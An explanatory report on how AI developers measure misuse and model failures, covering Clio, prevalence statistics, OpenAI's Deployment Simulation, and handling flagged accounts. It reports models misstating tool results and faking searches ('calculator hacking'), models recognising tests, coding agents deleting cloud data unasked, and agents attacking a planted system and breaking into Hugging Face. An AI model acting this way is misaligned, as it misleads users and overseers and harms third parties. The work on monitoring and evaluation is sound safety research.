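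Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought unexpected misuse was likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it used Clio to look for misuse that its pre-release tests hadn't covered. It also used Clio to look for misuse in conversations about politics and voting before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. In all these cases Anthropic used Clio only to find where to look. Authorised staff then reviewed the conversations, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

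Another use was to check the classifiers Anthropic already ran on Claude's traffic. The team had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they disagreed were informative.

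Some clusters had many flags and low ratings, which suggested false alarms. The classifiers often flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés, possibly because a résumé is full of personal details and Anthropic bans using Claude to track people. They also flagged programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed a character's weapons and damage scores.

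Other clusters had high ratings but few flags, which suggested that the classifiers had missed some harmful conversations. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The 31% does not measure the classifiers' recall, because some of the role-play may have been harmless.

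This method treats Claude's ratings as correct. They matched human ratings fairly well on the 200 hand-checked conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), so they are a reasonable guide to which clusters to review. But if Claude and the classifiers both fail to recognise a new slang word for a drug, a cluster of conversations using that word will seem harmless because it gets a low rating and few flags.

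Tamkin and colleagues also list limits that better models won't remove. Clio analyzes only the conversation, so it can't show what a user intended or did afterwards. It finds patterns across many conversations, so a single extreme case can go unnoticed. For example, Clio may group one request for ways to contaminate a town's reservoir with several hundred questions about water treatment. For the same reason, a run that finds no sign of a particular kind of abuse doesn't prove there was none.

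### What has followed Clio

Anthropic has since used the method mostly for research on how people work with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) described a study of about a million conversations from one week, which the company planned to repeat every six months. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. By August 2026 the company had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study their own questions.

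Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that results depend heavily on how researchers word a question, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewriting a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use.

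Other researchers have focused on privacy. Clio's filters depend on Claude following instructions, so they offer no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can change the output. Urania publishes slightly randomised keyword counts for each cluster, and a language model writes the description from the keywords alone. This protects users better, but a list such as "landlord, mould, rent" no longer shows who was asking for what. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with many conversations can affect several of the published statistics, so protecting one conversation at a time may not be enough to protect that user.

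Clio's filters can fail against a determined attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of a set of invented patients' chats. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers about protections it was exploring. For its 2026 research programme, Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the data it was about to publish, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues don't think this audit rules out their attack, which Anthropic considers possible but impractical.

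### Why the size of a cluster is not a count

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises researchers, for several reasons, not to treat the share of conversations in a cluster as the rate of the behavior named in its title. For example, finding that 2% of conversations fall into a cluster titled "uncritical sycophancy" does not show that Claude flatters people 2% of the time.

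Claude answers the question it is given, so when asked what went wrong in each conversation, it names a fault in every one, even if nothing went wrong. Clio's instructions also encourage clear descriptions of harm, which helps in spotting problems but makes ordinary behaviour sound worse than it is. For example, sound legal guidance can end up under the label "uncredentialed legal advice".

Two runs on the same data can also produce different clusters, and one topic may be split across several because Claude phrased its summaries differently. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions wanting to die, Clio may file the conversation under cooking. The accuracy figures from 2024 cover sorting by topic, not judgments about how Claude behaved or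 how a user felt.

Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains. A developer might discover through Clio that people are asking for help hiding an eating disorder, and then build a classifier to count those requests.

### Writing the definition

The best-known counts of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

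| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | not given |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | not given | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

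Some users count in more than one category, so the rows can't be added up. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who writes "I have the pills here" would count under both definitions, but someone who writes "they'd all be better off without me" might count only in the message figure.

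Before counting conversations about suicide, a team needs a definition that settles whether to include a novelist writing a suicide scene, a mother who pastes in her son's messages, a man describing an attempt he survived ten years ago, and a student who says her chemistry homework makes her "want to die". OpenAI writes these decisions into detailed guides that it calls taxonomies, and has outside mental health experts review them.

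The definition also needs a unit and a time period. The share of weekly users indicates how many people may need help, while the share of messages measures how often the model has to handle the subject. The share of users would probably be higher over a month than over a week, because some people raise the subject in only one week of the month.

### Drawing the sample

The measured rate of harmful conversations depends on how a developer samples them. Suppose 90% of conversations contain two answers from the model and 10% contain fifty. If the developer picks conversations at random, 10% of its sample will be long ones. If it picks answers at random and then reads the conversations they came from, about 74% will be long. If users show suicidal intent in 1% of long conversations and 0.1% of short ones, the first method gives a rate of 0.19% and the second a rate of 0.76%.

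Tamkin and colleagues used both methods, for different analyses, and said which one each analysis used. Either can be right. The first method describes the typical conversation, while the second is closer to describing how the model's time is used.

The sample matters just as much when a developer measures improvement. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update produced 65% fewer bad answers in real traffic than the August version of GPT-5. On a set of hard test conversations, automated graders rated 92% of the update's answers acceptable, up from 27%, which means 89% fewer bad ones. Clinicians who reviewed hard cases found 39% fewer bad answers, but compared with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI warns that it chose the hard conversations because models tend to fail on them, so error rates on them don't represent ordinary use.

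At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts. Developers therefore have software sort a much larger sample, then have people check some of its decisions.

### Grading the messages and checking the grader

The classifier or grader that sorts conversations needs a "none of these" category, or it will assign a fault to every conversation.

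Grading the user's messages and the model's answers separately also helps. In the system card addendum for the October 2025 update, OpenAI scored answers on a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks that an answer contains nothing OpenAI's rules prohibit. A bland answer that ignores a user's distress might well pass that check, so a developer also needs to grade whether the answer did what it should have.

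The grader's decisions then have to be compared with those of experts, who don't always agree with each other. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI reached the same conclusion in 71–77% of cases when judging whether the model's answers were desirable. That range doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.15% figure, and OpenAI did not report how often the clinicians agreed that a user was at risk.

How good 74% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians rate answers as undesirable. If two clinicians each rate half the answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 74% is an improvement. But if each rates only 15% undesirable, chance agreement rises to about 75%, and 74% is no better than guessing. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

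A sensible procedure is to have two or three clinicians independently label the same few hundred messages. They then discuss their disagreements, tighten the definition, and label a new batch. If they still disagree about many messages, the developer should report a range, from the number of messages that every clinician called a real case to the number that at least one did.

### Correcting the count

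At the rate OpenAI reported, 500 in a million messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. A grader with 90% recall would flag 450 of them. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 of the other 999,500 messages. Only 31% of the roughly 1,450 flagged messages would show such signs, and the share of messages flagged, 0.145%, would be almost three times the true rate of 0.05%.

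The developer can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is wrong. The flagged messages are the real cases that the grader caught plus the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on the false positive rate. Here is what the same 1,450 flags would imply at other rates, with recall still at 90%:

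| False positive rate | Real cases per million messages | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1,060 | 66% |
| 0.08% | about 720 | 45% |
| 0.10% | about 500 | 31% |
| 0.12% | about 280 | 17% |
| 0.145% | none | 0% |

If the false positive rate were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags would mean that about twice as many people had sent messages that needed attention. Either grader would look excellent, because they would correctly classify about 99.95% and 99.9% of harmless messages, respectively.

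Telling the false-flag rates in the table apart takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.1%, a test on 10,000 harmless messages would produce about ten false flags. With only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, a range that includes every rate in the table. A test on 100,000 harmless messages would narrow the estimate to between 260 and 710 real cases per million.

It is usually easier to have clinicians read some of the flagged messages and measure precision directly. The true rate is then the flagged rate times precision, divided by recall. If clinicians spend a few days reading 400 of the 1,450 flagged messages and find that 31% are real cases, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. That gives a much better estimate, of between about 430 and 570 real cases per million.

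The calculation still relies on the recall figure. If the grader catches only 45% of real cases rather than 90%, the true number is twice the estimate, and the developer could not tell from the flagged messages alone. To check recall, the developer can run a second, more sensitive grader over the unflagged messages and have people read the ones it flags. It can also test the original grader on messages written by clinicians, but these may be easier to spot than what people in distress type.

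Outsiders can run a version of that last test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts for ChatGPT's teen version. When these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted the linked parent account late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none had produced a timely alert. A test this small can show that a system misses cases, but not how often it misses them among real teenagers.

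### How far to trust the 2025 figures

OpenAI acknowledged most of these difficulties. In a footnote, it compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimated the same rate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But in the post, OpenAI gives no recall, precision or false positive rate for its estimates, and it doesn't say whether it corrected the published percentages or just reported the share that the software flagged.

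Grading errors can distort the figures for users more than those for messages. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count someone for the week, a person who sends 70 harmless messages that week has a 0.07% chance of being counted by mistake. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%. OpenAI may well require more than one flag, but it hasn't published the rule.

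The percentages are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude, much as OpenAI presented them. It called them its current best estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. News coverage was less careful. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, repeated a calculation that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 2.4 million confide suicidal thoughts. The second figure is twice 0.15% of 800 million users.

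OpenAI's warning also applies to later comparisons. If the company reported next year that 0.10% of users show suicidal intent, down from 0.15%, the fall could come from a narrower definition, a stricter grader or a real change among users. To separate these causes, OpenAI would need to run the old and new graders on the same sample and publish both results.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new percentages. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These tests measure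 how well the models answer, not how many users are in danger. The remaining 1% can't be multiplied by the number of real conversations, because the simulated conversations aren't a sample of real ones.

### When the count is zero

Sometimes a developer checks a large random sample of messages and finds no cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% for any rate up to about 3/*n*. So a developer that finds no cases in 100,000 messages can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.003%, which would still allow up to about 30,000 cases in a billion messages.

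Even this limit assumes the grader would have caught every case in the sample. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 60,000. The sample also has to be random, and the result applies only to the traffic sampled. To show that something happens less than once in a million messages, a developer would need to check three million messages without finding a case. The same arithmetic constrains OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting a new model's failures from past conversations.

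A small sample can show no failures even when the failure rate is well above zero. Clio's privacy test started from 5,000 conversations and found no private details in any cluster description. At about 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, that would be only about 50 descriptions. Finding no private details in 50 descriptions is consistent with a leak rate as high as 6%.

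## Forecasting a new model's failures from past conversations

The counts in the previous section describe models that people already use, but a developer would like similar figures before deciding whether to release a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating them, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has the unreleased model write the next answer in each, and counts the faults in those answers.

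In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. Two of the team, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, also worked on the 2024 study in which a model learned to single out vulnerable simulated users.

### Why ordinary tests make poor forecasts

Developers usually test a new model on prompts that staff or software wrote, or on real prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. These prompts show how a model behaves under pressure, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it will fail in everyday use.

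One reason is that a team can miss failures it doesn't test for. A team that checks for racist jokes and bad medical advice may never discover that the model falsely tells people it has phoned a restaurant for them.

The prompts are also not typical of everyday use. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21% of OpenAI's hard prompts about harassment, but only about 0.063% of answers broke the harassment rules in the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues measured.

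Finally, models can often recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with a real user. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend.

Real conversations help with all three problems. They include requests nobody thought to test, they contain each kind of request about as often as people make it, and they look like ordinary use because they came from it.

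### The five steps

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any new faults to the list and freeze the grader's instructions for each one. The share of answers with a fault is the forecast.
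5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked the old model for a bus route and then whether the last bus runs on Sundays. The simulation keeps the conversation through the Sunday question, and the new model answers it. If the new model invents a timetable in 30 of 100,000 simulated answers, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.

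The fifth step makes the forecast testable. It doesn't correct for grader error, because a grader that misses invented timetables before release will also miss them afterwards.

The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have replied to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### Predicting which faults will become more common

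Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of fault for GPT-5.4, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool results. The team made the forecasts for the earlier releases in hindsight.

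The result most favorable to the simulation is how well it predicted whether real failure rates would rise or fall. The team compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led to bad answers. OpenAI has such prompts for nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give.

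However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the hard prompts were right 9 times and the simulation 8 times.

Extremism also accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 correct, against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts. These misses are still a fair criticism of the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse.

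### Predicting how common each fault will be

The team also forecast actual rates. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 times across its forecasts, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers would be about 15 or 7. Some were far worse. These are six of the twenty results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
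|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning suggests is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It failed to predict a similar jump in answers that encourage emotional reliance. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

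The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay the same as with the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two forecasts were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

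The team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* cases in *N* answers, the loss is:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower loss is better, and the loss is large when a forecast puts a fault's probability near zero but the fault then occurs often. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's poor forecast of fabricated facts roughly cancelled out its gain from forecasting misstated tool results well. Calculator hacking accounts for almost 90% of the remaining deficit, but the simulation would have been slightly behind even without it.

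Where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. OpenAI considers these changes the most important, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them. The simulation was closer in only 3 of the other 9 categories. The team says this is because many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when little has changed.

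The simulation had a lower loss than rates estimated from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But those estimates were a weak baseline, because the team converted hard-prompt scores into expected rates by fitting a line for each category to results from only three earlier models.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. If someone asks for a 15% tip on an $84 meal, for example, the model might type the calculation into the browser tool and present the answer as something it had looked up. The amount may well be right, but the user gets a false account of where it came from.

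The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. It is the only significant new misaligned behaviour the team knows of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release and ran the automated audit on the results, the audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before launch. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, the fault was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when it ran the test.

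The method did much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It forecast about one case in 59,000 answers, but the real rate was about one in 2,800, 21 times as high. A release team relying on this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly gone, when its rate had tripled since GPT-5.2.

The audit also has limits with rarer faults. The team audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The team assumed that the audit would detect any new fault that occurred at least ten times. A fault that occurs once in 35,000 answers would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, the result is good evidence against new faults at least that common, but it provides little evidence about rarer ones. Calculator hacking is the only real case that tests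 the assumption.

### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 it registered revised forecasts, which came too late to inform the release. The team says none of its members looked at the real outcomes until April 21, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit.

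After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. It had estimated the hard-prompt rates incorrectly, and it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look less impressive, and the team made them anyway. The paper gives the results for all three versions:

| Version | Closer than unchanged rates | Closer than hard-prompt estimates |
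|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, before the team saw outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected after the team saw outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts OpenAI had before the release didn't beat either alternative by more than chance could explain. The final result against the hard prompts falls just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes.

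Readers of shorter accounts could easily miss this. In its blog post, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases (92%), but doesn't mention that it failed to beat the assumption of no change.

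### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong for two main reasons. The simulation may not reproduce the real product closely enough, for instance because its browser tool works differently. Or people may talk to the new model about different things than they did with the old one.

To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues made an extra measurement after GPT-5.4's release. They reran GPT-5.4 in the simulation, but on openings from its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. Three rates were then available for each fault:

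- A: GPT-5.4's rate in real use
- B: GPT-5.4's rate in the simulation, on openings from GPT-5.4 conversations
- C: GPT-5.4's rate in the simulation, on openings from GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast)

A and B come from the same model and the same mix of conversations, so a gap between them points to a mismatch between the simulation and the real product. B and C come from the same model in the same simulation, so a gap between them points to a change in the conversations. The overall error is the product of the two:

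C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

In an invented example, a fault occurs 40 times per 100,000 answers in real use, 10 times in the simulation on GPT-5.4's conversations, and 8 times in the simulation on GPT-5.2's older conversations, which is the forecast. The simulated environment lowers the rate by a factor of 4 and the older conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is a fifth of the real rate. If the rate on GPT-5.2's conversations had been 20, the two errors would have partly cancelled and the forecast would have been half the real rate. A developer that compared only the forecast with the real rate would not learn that its simulation was off by a factor of 4.

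For GPT-5.4, differences between the simulated environment and the real product caused most of the largest errors. A perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error from 21 times to about 2.5 times. The team suspects the main cause was generating the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it says it has since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can repair a simulation, whereas they can't control what people ask.

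However, the 2.5 figure comes from two similar models released a few months apart. A new tool or a major news event could change people's conversations much more. Even with the same model, rates changed from week to week, and for the median category they changed more than they did between models. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during the period. The team now thinks using only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

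### The conversations left out

The ChatGPT study covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out:

- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- traffic through the API
- traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

The forecasts therefore don't cover a clinic's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's API, a tenant who uploads a lease and asks whether she can break it, or a teenager who uses a Temporary Chat to avoid leaving a record. Failure rates in these conversations could be higher or lower. Comparing the forecasts with real rates after release doesn't resolve this, because OpenAI measured those rates on traffic with the same exclusions.

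The team also got weaker but still useful forecasts from the public WildChat conversations, which outsiders can use. It encourages other developers to test how well public data predict their own models' safety.

### Whether the model notices the simulation

To measure test recognition, the team had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete records of the model's conversations and tasks and judge whether each was real use or a test. The copy classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of simulated ones. For six groups of ordinary tests, covering coding, mathematics, cheating and deception, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The copy's reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model's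 abilities.

The team also used a monitor to check GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 0.8% to 76% in the ordinary tests.

These results support using real conversations, but the comparison favours the simulation in two ways. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had taken part in, whereas an unreleased model has to continue from an older model's answers and might notice the difference. OpenAI also says that many of its own tests already use real traffic and don't have this problem, so the contrast is mainly with artificial tests.

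### Simulating agents

An agent's next step often depends on something outside the conversation. Suppose an unreleased coding agent tries to delete a folder. Running the command on a live system could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast, but blocking it would change what the agent does next.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that a real system might have given. It has four aids:

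- the original conversation, including what the tools returned at the time
- a copy of the code as it was at that moment, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

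OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks and found rates of misaligned behaviour that roughly matched the real ones. This check matters more, because a simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rates. The tasks all came from OpenAI's staff, and only from traffic for which the team had the full state of the code, so the results may not carry over to customers' agents.

### Forecasts in later system cards

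OpenAI has published estimates of this kind in several system cards. In March 2026, it estimated that about 47 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers would break its harassment policy. Williams and colleagues later measured 63, though the two figures may come from different versions of the measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave similar estimates in April, including 56 per 100,000 for harassment. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

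OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) did not compare the GPT-5.5 estimates with what happened. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison, and that it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards. Improving a forecasting method is reasonable, but a developer that does so can't check its last forecast unless it also keeps the old measurement running.

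In the July card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It expects disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers about mental health to fall by a similar proportion. It also expects Sol to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often, and it found no calculator hacking in the simulation. OpenAI tested many categories with a loose significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the changes could easily be noise.

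The card's method handles simulation errors better than the original study's did. OpenAI simulated both models and compared the two simulations, so a bias that affects both equally should cancel out. It also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with real use, which measures the environment error before the new model's release. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

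Readers still can't compare forecasts across cards. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models on harassment, so most of the drop must come from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment.

The July card does report an outcome for one forecast. The simulation of coding agents inside OpenAI predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it found increases of a similar size when it monitored Sol's actual internal use.

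In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again forecast the behaviour of coding agents inside the company. On 54,218 past tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned actions 34 times, compared with 73 times for Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The chapters on safety and alignment include no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and don't report how the July forecasts turned out.

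Astra also seems more likely to suspect a test. Its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, although a model's reasoning may not reveal every such suspicion.

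The Astra card also illustrates why developers still need deliberately hard tests. In the simulation of ordinary coding work, Sol received serious flags on 0.135% of tasks. OpenAI also gave Sol some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark, with production safeguards off and a vulnerable system planted nearby that was not part of the assignment. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI built this test after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on problems from the same benchmark. A random sample of everyday coding tasks may contain few or no such situations.

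## Responding to flagged accounts and incidents

When a user keeps describing a shooting, someone has to read the conversation and decide whether to close the account and whether to call the police, often without knowing whether the user is planning a crime or writing a novel. A developer can't make these decisions just from knowing how often users talk about violence.

### The steps and their errors

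OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software flags conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

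A complete response also includes fixing whatever the case exposed in the model or its safeguards, and writing down what happened. The developer can err in either direction at every step:

| Step | Choice | Cost of acting too readily | Cost of acting too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | How alarming a message must look | Reviewers read thousands of harmless private chats | Nobody sees the dangerous one |
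| Human review | How much of the user's history to read | Strangers read intimate material | A reviewer mistakes a plan for fiction |
| Account action | Warn, restrict, ban or keep watching | A crime novelist loses her account | The user keeps getting help |
| Warning to police or victim | How likely and how near the harm must be | Police turn up at the home of someone harmless | Police never get the chance to stop an attack |
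| Change to model or safeguards | How broadly to block | The model refuses a history student | The next user gets the same dangerous answer |
| Written account | What to record, what to publish and when | Publication exposes the user or helps imitators | Nobody can check the decision or learn from it |

The sensitivity of the flagging software affects how much time reviewers have for each case. Suppose the software flags 5,000 conversations a day and each takes ten minutes to review. That requires about 104 people working eight-hour days. If the developer makes the software more sensitive and the number of flags triples, the same staff have a little over three minutes per case, which is enough to read one alarming message but not the two months of conversation around it. OpenAI notes that some risks show only in a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. Making the software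 more sensitive can therefore make the whole process worse unless the developer also hires more reviewers.

Human review reduces users' privacy even when reviewers make no mistakes. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

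Banning an account stops the user from getting help through it, but it also stops the developer from monitoring that person. If the user returns with a new email address, reviewers see an account with no history. The user also knows that something they wrote triggered the ban, and may word their requests more carefully. OpenAI says it aims to ban a user's other accounts and to detect new ones.

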